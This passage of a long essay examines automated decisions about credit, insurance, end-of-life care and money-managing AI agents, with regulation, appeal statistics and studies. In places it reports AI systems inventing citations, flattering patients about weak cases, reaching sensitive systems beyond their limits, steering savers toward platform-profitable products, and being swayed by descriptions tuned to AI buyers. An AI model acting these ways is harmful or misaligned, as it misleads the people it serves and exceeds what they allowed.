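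The Act also doesn't give the nurse a right to have a person reconsider her application. Her strongest protection is the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must tell her which agency supplied the report. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the agency usually has to investigate within 30 days.

Disputes over credit report errors often succeed. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their credit reports. About a quarter found and disputed an error that might affect their score, and about a fifth of all participants got at least one report changed. A score changed for 13% of participants, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. Most corrections therefore made little difference to what people would pay for a loan, but the chance of a better category is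 worth an afternoon's work. These consumers had expert help, though, which people who are refused credit usually lack.

### Rules that are changing

Several of these rights are changing. The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as one example. The Act also covers the use of AI to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a significant decision and the AI system's role in it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions a person makes with the help of AI, so it could help someone whose loan officer relied on a score when refusing the loan.

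The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation gives companies until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems of this kind and until August 2028 for others. The duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight stay the same, but borrowers will wait another 16 months before lenders have to meet them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the package, which Parliament approved in June, as support for companies that have to comply. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval on June 29.

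Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would have restructured the article, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The governments resisted, and an early Council draft seemed to have dropped the restructuring. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of May 21, kept a smaller change that matters for loans, to the exception for decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Under the draft's explanatory text, a company could automate such a decision even if a human could have made it. A bank could then use the exception even if its staff could read the application, which makes necessity a rather weak requirement. The applicant would keep her right to ask for a human afterwards, but a person might review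 her application only after a refusal, and only if she asked.

EU governments settled their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final law can begin only when Parliament has agreed on its own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applied in late October.

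The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions and can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene and contest it. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records. The Act also treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision should still count as automated if a clerk signs whatever the software produces.

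California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 on automated decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using such a system, explain on request how it reached its result, and let people opt out unless they offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules apply only where software replaces human judgment. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, look at other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision, which are among the conditions for a real review.

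The rules may help the nurse less than she would expect, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, along with many medical records and credit reports. Although the rules include lending and healthcare, many lenders and insurers will be able to argue that the data they used is exempt.

### State laws on insurers' software

Some US states have separate rules for health insurers. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional can deny care as medically unnecessary, and any AI tool must use the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups. Texas went further in 2025 and barred the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to personally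 review each such denial and use independent judgment.

Apart from the Texas ban, these laws mostly require human review, which can be a mere formality, as with Cigna's batch signatures. A patient can't easily find out whether her insurer obeyed them, so enforcement depends largely on regulators with access to the insurer's systems.

Many patients are not covered by these state laws. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover roughly two-thirds of American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. The state laws may not last in their present form, since the Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI. Congress was also considering AI legislation in May, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

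A less noticed federal rule may help more people. Since January 2026, it has required Medicare Advantage insurers and several other kinds of health plan to give a specific reason when they deny prior authorization. If the insurer wanted proof of six weeks of physical therapy, for example, the clinic can send that proof the same day it learns the reason.

### Few people appeal, and many of them win

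An American patient can usually appeal to the insurer first and then to an outside reviewer, but people rarely do, according to KFF's figures for 2023. On the federal insurance marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed. In California, patients can request an independent medical review of decisions that insurers have refused to change, and roughly seven in ten of those who use it get the treatment they requested.

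Of every 1,000 prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a full or partial reversal. No one appealed the other 883, so they stood unless the clinic sent in a new request, which these figures don't count.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and many win because the clinic adds a document that the insurer hadn't seen, so the 82% success rate of appeals can't be applied to all denials. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of denials from large Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not anyone had appealed. About 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, which would come to about 130 wrong denials in every 1,000. The 96 reversals don't show that appeals catch most of these, because the patients who win may not be the ones whose denials the inspector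 general would have counted as wrong.

Many patients probably don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Others are too ill to appeal, or the sum in dispute is too small to be worth several evenings of paperwork. The legal right to appeal adds very little to these patients' agency.

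Appeals also take time. A Medicare Advantage insurer normally has 30 days to decide an appeal about treatment the patient hasn't had yet, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. Winning an appeal doesn't undo a month of severe pain. The delay costs the insurer little, and unchallenged denials save it money, so high success rates on appeal don't by themselves give an insurer much reason to deny less often.

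Much less is known about lending. Lenders seldom publish how many refused applicants ask for a human review or how often the review changes the decision, so nobody yet knows whether Article 22 helps many Europeans get loans.

### Appeals written by AI

Patients have started using AI to appeal insurance denials. Semuels (2026) presents this in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* as a way to fight back against insurers that use AI to deny care. A patient can give a chatbot the denial letter, her plan's coverage rules and her medical records, and ask for a letter that answers the insurer's reason point by point. Specialized services do much the same. Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health are free, and Claimable charges a fee.

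Claimable has reported that it wins more than 80% of its appeals. That is similar to the rate in Medicare Advantage, where people won about 82% of their appeals in 2023, mostly without such tools, but much higher than the marketplace's 44%. The right comparison depends on which patients, treatments and insurers the company handles. If the company chooses its cases, it can also raise its success rate by choosing strong ones. To find out whether the letters help, researchers would have to offer the tool to a random half of a group of patients with denials and compare how many in each half get their treatment.

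AI may do more good by getting more people to appeal than by improving the appeals people would make anyway. In the earlier example of 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, 21 more patients would win if AI made every existing appeal succeed. If it instead doubled the number of appeals, and only half of the additional ones succeeded, about 58 more would win.

Chatbots sometimes invent medical studies, and an insurer that finds a fake citation in an appeal letter has reason to doubt the rest of it. A sycophantic chatbot may also tell a patient that she has a strong case when she doesn't, and she may lose weeks that she could have spent finding another treatment. Her doctor can catch both problems if he has time to read the draft.

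If appeal letters become nearly free to write, insurers may receive several times as many and use software to read them, and patients could then need AI just to keep up. But a human or outside reviewer still has to decide the hard cases at the insurer's expense, so careless denials may cost more than they save if enough patients appeal.

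## Can a machine say what a patient would want?

An unconscious patient can't appeal a refusal or tell her doctor that a list ranks treatments by the wrong goal. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a patient, a 26-year-old woman called S. Her heart stopped, and the lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

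S can no longer understand her options or stop anything herself. The only condition of meaningful agency that other people can still meet for her is letting her own values guide the decision. Doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a close relative, to try to do this through "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. If nobody can tell what she would choose, the surrogate chooses what best serves her medical interests.

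### How well relatives guess

Surrogates predict patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) takes this figure from a 2006 review by the same researchers, which covered 16 studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. In one study, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that recovery was unlikely. They said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately guessed their answers.

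Surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no better than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing those wishes beforehand didn't make the predictions more accurate. In several studies, doctors did even worse than relatives.

Part of the trouble is that people use their own preferences as a guide. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships made imaginary end-of-life decisions and predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves. Some surrogates may not be trying to predict at all. A daughter may know that her father would refuse a ventilator and still be unable to refuse it for him. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American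 women, thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences.

Real surrogates could be less accurate than 68%, since the people in these studies were not in an intensive care unit. Researchers can't easily check, because an unconscious patient can't tell them what they would want.

### Two kinds of predictor

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a rule based on survey data could predict patients' wishes as well as their relatives could. In one US survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The researchers used findings like this to write a simple rule. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule used no information about the patient except her medical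 outlook, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions about their background, health, values and goals for care, and about whether they would want treatment in 10 to 20 situations. A statistical model would then link people's characteristics to their choices. Suppose a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of recovering her ability to think and communicate. The clinician would enter these facts and get the probability that she would want treatment. Her surrogate and doctors would consider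 the result only if both her wishes and her medical interests were unclear, and they would do so together.

Earp and colleagues want to base the prediction on the patient's own words. Their personalized predictor would be a language model further trained on her emails, blog posts, health records and recorded conversations with doctors, and ideally on her answers to questions about treatment. It would estimate what she would choose, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved. At first, relatives with legal authority would decide how to use it. For S, the model might predict that she would want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

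### Seventy refusals and thirty acceptances

Suppose 100 unconscious patients could receive the same life-sustaining treatment. If they could speak, 70 would refuse it and 30 would accept it. One hospital always predicts refusal. Another asks surrogates, who are right 68% of the time in each group.

| Method | Errors among the 70 who would refuse | Errors among the 30 who would accept | Correct out of 100 |
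|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict refusal | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Ask surrogates | about 22 | about 10 | about 68 |

The first hospital is slightly more accurate, but it treats nobody, so its patients' wishes make no difference to what happens to them. At the second hospital, a patient who wants the treatment has a 68% chance of getting it, compared with 32% for one who doesn't. The surrogates respect agency more because their answers depend at least partly on the person. However, they also treat 22 people against their wishes, all of whom would have been better off at the first hospital.

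The two kinds of error also differ in seriousness. The first hospital lets 30 people who wanted treatment die, compared with about 10 at the second. Anyone who thinks wrongly withholding treatment is even 10% worse than wrongly giving it should prefer the surrogates. Doctors can stop a treatment later but can't reverse a death, though years in a condition the patient dreaded are also a serious harm.

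The survey figure is still useful to the second hospital. Surrogates there would report a refusal for about 57 of 100 patients and be right about 83% of them. They would report an acceptance for the other 43 or so and be right about only 48%, because most patients there would refuse. Odds this close to even are a better reason to start treatment for a fixed period and then reconsider than to overrule every surrogate who accepts, even though overruling them would be slightly more accurate. These figures assume that surrogates err equally often with patients who would refuse and patients who would accept, which may not be true of real surrogates.

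A predictor's overall accuracy can therefore hide how often it is right about people who want something unusual, which is what matters most about it.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working predictor built with machine learning. Two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticized the personalized proposal. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data a hospital would probably have, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the person's choice more accurately than the person's own partner did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

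Predicting people's wishes better than their partners did is impressive, but the result concerns one question in a survey of people who could answer for themselves. The first hospital in the example was also right 70% of the time.

In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of a language model for predicting a patient's preferences. They are encouraged by a study in which language models simulated 1,052 real people after long interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage, but the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeated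 their own answers 80% of the time, the simulations' accuracy would be 85% of that, or 68%, the same as the surrogates' score. Earp and colleagues also cite work by Nolan and colleagues in which language models gave medically reasonable recommendations from simulated clinical notes and patients' value profiles, though a reasonable recommendation may not be what the patient would choose.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot more directly as a stand-in for the patient. They built ACPAgent on GPT-4o for advance care planning, in which people say what care they would want if they could no longer decide. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, told it which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. The participants then considered five scenarios, from a treatable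 infection to the last weeks of an illness with relatives arguing over CPR. They made their own choice in each scenario before seeing ACPAgent's decision and reasons, then gave it feedback for the next round.

After reading ACPAgent's reasons, participants agreed with its answer in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. It matched the choice they had already made in only 56 cases, or about 75%. In nine of the other 19, participants changed their minds and agreed with it. For an unconscious patient, the 75% is the relevant figure, since nobody can show her the reasons and ask again. Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 choices, although a designer would have to know the popular answers in advance. The personal details therefore seem to have added little, at least in this small group.

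The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. One participant said the bot gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling", so it may have helped some people see what their values implied. Another complained that it was "very agreeable" and should have challenged him more.

### What people wanted the software to do

Sim and colleagues sorted participants' ideas about ACPAgent into four roles:

- a conversation partner that helps people work out their values while they can still decide;
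- a teaching tool for rehearsing difficult situations;
- a legal proxy that defends their recorded wishes if relatives or doctors disagree;
- a proxy whose decisions need a human's approval.

One woman said she would trust ACPAgent over doctors, and sometimes over relatives "that want you to live no matter what". A man who had agreed with it in four of his five scenarios still thought such a painful decision could never be left to it. The researchers favor using it as an advocate that presents the patient's wishes and reasons to the people who decide. That may be most useful to someone without a close relative. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to act for them.

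### A prediction is not a choice

Even if software predicts that S would refuse the feeding, S has not refused it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the question. The same is true of S's husband, who would also be guessing, so the lack of an actual refusal is no reason to prefer his judgment to the software's prediction.

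Defenders of delegation can add that people could choose the predictor in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people say in an advance directive whether they would rather rely on a surrogate or on a prediction. Choosing the prediction after thinking about it would be delegation in Gerald Dworkin's sense. This option would not help S, who, like most people, never completed a directive.

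Doctors also cannot assume that everyone wants their family to decide. *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* reports a survey in which 33.9% of people who had not named a surrogate wanted their doctors to decide, as did 21.8% of those who had named one. Many who preferred relatives said it was because their relatives knew what they wanted, but the accuracy studies give reason to doubt this.

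It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Suppose a patient always refused drips because she was terrified of needles, though she badly wanted to live. Earp and colleagues accept the philosopher Schwan's argument that the prediction should follow her deeper values rather than the choice she would have made. That seems right in this case, but someone then has to decide which of a patient's choices to discount, and this could become algorithmic paternalism. One of Sim's participants, a widow, wanted CPR in most of the scenarios although she thought it seldom worked, because her children would feel less guilty if the doctors had tried. A predictor could easily treat her choice as a mistake, although sparing her children guilt was what she cared about most. Predicting deeper values would also make accuracy harder to test, because researchers could no longer just compare predictions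 with what people say they would choose.

### Other people's reasons

The population-based predictor might recommend against feeding S because most women like her would refuse it. Critics object that S herself would never have refused for that reason. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives often know what someone wants without knowing why. If Grandpa has said he would refuse treatment with less than a 25% chance of recovery, his family can respect that without understanding why. This is true, but his family is relying on what he said himself, which is a different kind of evidence from a statistic about men his age.

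The personalized predictor is supposed to supply the missing evidence. In one example, it points to an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, responds that the family should read such an email if it exists. They could see when he wrote it and to whom, and perhaps whether he was joking, all of which the model can lose in training. If no such evidence exists, the model relies on general patterns but may still sound like the patient, and the family can't tell whether its answer is based on anything he said. Marchegiani proposes using software instead to search the patient's records and show the family the patient's own statements for and against the treatment.

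That is the better design when a patient has said something clear. It helps less when her records contain only hundreds of faint hints, which a search might miss and a grieving family would struggle to weigh. A personalized model might combine those hints into a useful prediction. To show that it can, its developers would need to test it on people who can still say what they want, and it would have to predict their answers more accurately than a model given only their age, education and religion.

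General patterns can also bias predictions in a particular direction. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A model trained on past orders would learn this pattern but not which explanation applies to a particular patient.

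### Old records and records that software helped to write

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* reports that studies that followed patients for longer periods found that their end-of-life goals and preferences changed. It adds that earlier reviews found stable preferences but relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

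Relatives' memories and written directives go out of date too, and a predictor could at least include what the patient wrote last month. But healthy people tend to assume that they will want the same things when they are ill, so even an email from last week may be a poor guide to what its author would want after a stroke.

Software may also have shaped the record. If people plan their care with a chatbot, a predictor later trained on those conversations may partly learn the chatbot's opinions. One ACPAgent user said the bot seemed to be training her, and the co-writing experiment showed that an assistant's slant can affect what people say they believe. Doctors and relatives influence patients too. A simple precaution is to record the person's own answer before the software gives one, as Sim and colleagues did.

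### What is left for the family

At least a third of surrogates find the decision a serious emotional burden, according to Rid and Wendler, and many cope better if they feel they are carrying out the patient's wishes. One of Sim's participants recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else, and "it wasn't the way she wanted to go". A prediction, or just a reminder of what she had said, might have helped him carry out her wishes and made the decision easier for him.

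A prediction could also make matters worse for relatives. A son who learns that his mother had a 30% chance of wanting the treatment he refused may find that number hard to forget. Critics also worry that relatives who disagree with a prediction will feel they have to disprove it. Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to use the predictor, unless the patient had wanted it used. They add that a disagreement might reveal when relatives are following their own needs instead of the patient's wishes. That is possible, but tests so far give only weak grounds for assuming that the software is right and the relative is wrong. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022), surrogates thought predictors were a good idea but wanted to decide how to use them.

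A 60% prediction would probably not settle the dispute between S's husband and her parents, but a message in which she had discussed a similar case might. Ballantyne and Style, two commentators to whom Earp and colleagues reply, suggest using the predictor much earlier, to draft an advance directive that the person can correct while she still can. If she reads the draft, changes what is wrong and signs it, the instructions are her own choice, and her family does not have to guess about anything the directive covers.

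## Can a person stay in charge of an AI agent that manages money?

Managing savings should be one of the easier things to delegate to an AI agent while staying in charge, because people can see the results within days and change their minds. People who write an advance directive, by contrast, give instructions for a situation they may never face, and they won't be able to correct those instructions if it arises. How easily people can stay in charge of a financial agent in practice depends mostly on what it may do without asking and on who supplied it.

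### From assisting to acting

In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review of how AI could change personal finance by 2030. Sheldon Mills, who led the review, expects AI to move from helping people decide to acting for them. He describes this shift with a spectrum of five stages, based on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each stage is named after the human's role, so at the "consultant" stage the AI consults the person.

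| Person's role | What the AI does | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Summarizes a product's terms | Inaccurate answers |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Compares savings products as the person refines the search | Influence that resembles advice |
| Consultant | Leads and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching accounts | Too much reliance, too little challenge |
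| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to sign off | Fills in a transfer | Badly set permissions |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Carries out approved actions and logs them | Unclear consent, accountability and redress |

ChatGPT's personal finance feature is at about the third stage, since it can propose a transfer but can't make one. Robinhood's trading agent is at the fifth. Mills doesn't expect every service to go that far. He thinks firms will automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and keep stronger controls on large or consequential ones.

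The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) drew on a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers. One in five adults, or about 11 million people, were open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, which is a little worrying because mistakes there can be among the hardest to undo. But most people were not open to the idea, and saying yes in a survey is a much smaller step than giving software access to a bank account.

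Trust, control and access mattered most to the people surveyed. According to an industry comment in Retail Banker International, their conditions included clear protection when something goes wrong and a human they can reach. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realized that formal complaint and compensation routes would not apply.

The main argument for agents is that they could help people who don't get round to managing their money. Mills reports that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain £3 billion a year. The real gain would probably be smaller. Mills notes that banks could change their prices and products if enough agents kept moving money around.

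### Which products already move money

People could give software limited control over their money before today's chatbots existed. Since 2022, the largest UK banks have had to support "variable recurring payments" between a customer's own accounts. The customer authorizes an app once, sets a cap on each payment and on the total for a period, and can cancel the permission later. The app can then move spare cash into savings without asking again. The software may be very simple, but the arrangement shows that banks can enforce a standing permission with limits.

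Robinhood's agents trade without asking the user, but only within their separate account. Shopping agents have tended to require the user's approval before buying. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, ChatGPT could pass an order and payment details to a seller, but the user had to confirm each purchase.

British banks have moved more slowly than they hoped, or at least with less publicity. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers, and that the FCA's chief data officer expected early consumer products "in earnest" at the start of 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the FCA was still talking to companies that wanted to offer personal agents in the UK. An agent that runs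 someone's whole financial life is therefore still mostly a plan in the UK. In the United States, Citigroup's ban on outside agents logging in would keep such an agent out of its customers' accounts.

### What a mandate contains

A mandate is the permission that an agent acts under. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard announced in September 2025, turns mandates into digitally signed records. If the shopper is present, she signs the exact basket and price. If she will be away, she signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy only if the offer meets them. The signature is useful evidence of what she allowed, but it can't show that she understood it.

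Suppose a woman has £2,000 in her current account, the British term for a checking account, and wants an agent to put some of it to work. She could give it a loose mandate or a tighter one:

| Part of the mandate | Loose version | Tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Maximize interest | Earn interest on money she won't need this month |
| Limits | £2,000 per transfer | £1,200 a month, with at least £800 left in the account |
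| Actions needing confirmation | None | Any new provider, and any transfer she can't reverse |
| Record | Monthly total | Each transfer, the reason for it and the alternatives |
| Revocation | By written request | At once, including transfers not yet sent |
| Liability | Not mentioned | The provider pays if the agent breaks a limit |

An agent with a cap of £100 per payment but no monthly cap could still empty the account by making 20 payments. A minimum balance protects her better, because it applies however the agent divides up the transfers.

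She can revoke the agent's authority to stop its next action, but that won't bring back money it has already locked away or spent. In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, warns that an agent might compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, too fast for its user to follow. Revocation is little help then, so the confirmation rule has to cover whatever she can't undo.

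Banks also need to know whose instructions they are receiving. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review calls for separate digital identities for the customer and the agent, along with authority that is limited, revocable and verifiable. Without these, a bank can't easily tell a customer's agent from one controlled by a thief.

### The £600 repair

Suppose the woman chose the loose mandate. The agent moves £1,800 into a 30-day account that pays 5% a year, where it will earn £7.50. The next day her boiler breaks down, and the repair costs £600. She has £200 left, so she goes £400 overdrawn at 40% a year. When her savings come back 29 days later, the overdraft has cost her about £13, and she is a little over £5 worse off than if the agent had not moved the money.

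The agent followed its instruction exactly. She had not told it that ready cash was worth anything to her.

Even an agent that knew a £600 bill was coming could have justified locking the money up, if it compared that with leaving the money idle. The overdraft costs about 44p a day, so she would have come out slightly ahead if the boiler had lasted another two weeks. If a breakdown were equally likely on any day of the month, the overdraft would cost £6.67 on average, which is less than the £7.50 in interest.

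But the lock should be compared with an easy-access account, not with leaving the money idle. If that account pays 4%, it would earn £6.00 in the month, so the lock adds only £1.50. Taking out £400 for the repair would cost her about 67p in lost interest on average, whereas the overdraft would cost £6.67. The lock is worth it only if the chance of such a bill in any month is below one in four.

That calculation still includes only money. Someone who loses sleep over an overdraft, or whose bank would refuse to lend her the £400, might gladly give up £1.50 a month to keep the cash available. The agent couldn't learn how much she minds being overdrawn from a better forecast of boiler failures. Under the tighter mandate, it would have avoided the problem without any forecast, because it would have locked up £1,200, earned £5, and left her enough to pay for the repair.

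### Who pays for an agent's mistake

UK payment firms generally have to cover unauthorized payments, and agents make it harder to say which payments those are. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month without authorizing each purchase individually. If the agent spends £150, the extra £50 looks unauthorized. If it spends £90 on the wrong printer, the user has probably still authorized the payment. If a dishonest seller tricks the agent into spending the £90, Pinsent Masons thinks it is unclear whether the loss would fall on the user, the AI developer, the payment firm or the merchant. It suggests that regulators might split authorization into stages, starting with the user's permission to act within set limits.

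Other protections were also designed for people who do their own buying. A UK credit card company shares the seller's liability for many purchases over £100, but this shared liability depends on a link between the card company, buyer and seller, which an intermediary can break. The consumer group Which? warns that the standard of caution the law expects from consumers may become obsolete when AI agents act for them.

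The FCA has not answered all of this, but *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. They should understand how much autonomy the system has and be able to control its risks as they arise. When a customer's agent contacts a firm, the firm should work out what the customer has allowed, how the customer can get help, and whether to accept the agent's payments. A company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider if its agent gives financial advice or arranges credit.

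Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance* (2026) highlights another FCA warning that, without strict access controls, agents have got into sensitive systems and data even while pursuing legitimate aims. So a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is weaker than one the bank enforces. If the woman's bank refuses any transfer that would take her balance below £800, that limit holds even if the agent has misread her mandate.

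Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that, under the FCA's guidance, consumers can choose to approve each transaction or let an agent act within preset limits. The FCA also encourages them to find out beforehand what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on October 19, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and tests in its AI Lab. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples mainly cover accountability, resilience when systems fail, and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones. They help firms apply existing rules, since the FCA has long said it won't write special ones for AI. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported on November 30 that the regulator thinks agents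 need clear limits to protect consumers.

This settles who answers to the regulator when an agent fails, but not who refunds the £90, and the customer will probably care more about the refund.

Three of Mills's seven recommendations to the FCA bear directly on customers' control. He wants the FCA to secure and adapt the boundary of what it regulates, lay the foundations for agents that handle money, and develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage their finances. The other four concern coordination across the financial system, monitoring of autonomous models, a larger AI Lab, and the regulator's own use of AI in supervision. By October the FCA was incorporating six of the seven into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

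### Whose interests the agent serves

A clear mandate doesn't help much if the agent also serves someone else's interests. Suppose a platform's agent is choosing an account for a saver's £5,000. One account pays 4.8% interest and earns the platform nothing. Another pays 4.5% and earns the platform £40 for each new customer. If the agent picks the second, the saver loses £15 a year and the platform gains £40. The agent could also move her money again next year for another £40, and she might take the switch as a sign of good service.

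A bank has a simpler conflict of interest. Its agent may search only the bank's own accounts and truthfully report that it found the best rate available. The Consumer Duty, the FCA's main rule on how firms treat retail customers, requires the bank to avoid foreseeable harm and support customers' financial objectives. The duty should prevent the worst abuses, but it doesn't generally require a bank to send customers to a rival.

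Salespeople and comparison websites have always had conflicts of interest, and investors in the index-fund experiment followed a biased chatbot's advice even when they knew about its conflict. An agent at the observer stage removes the last chance to reconsider that people have when they take advice but make the purchase themselves.

Mills expects control of customer-facing AI to become a major source of market power, because the AI's owner can influence which products it shows customers and how it ranks them. Insurance News quotes the review's description of such agents as "powerful gatekeepers". This supports the view that the real issue is institutional power. It also complicates the case for delegation, because a person may freely choose to delegate without knowing whom she is delegating to.

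A saver with £2,000 could pay for an agent that works only for her. At £5 a month, it would cost £60 a year, while an extra percentage point of interest would earn her only £20. An independent agent makes sense for someone with £50,000, but it is rarely worthwhile for someone with £2,000, who will probably use one that somebody else pays for. This may be the best argument for the public-interest service that Mills recommends, at least if the service stays independent of the companies whose products it compares.

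### How AI agents choose products

An agent with no conflict of interest can still choose badly. Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built a mock online store, had AI models from 2025 and earlier shop in it, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels. Randomizing position let them separate its effect from that of quality.

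All the models favored products in the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products labeled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those the platform endorsed. This is partly reasonable, but a platform can endorse whatever it likes. The researchers also had an AI model make small changes to sellers' product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. In some cases, this substantially increased the seller's share of sales, even though the product was no better than before.

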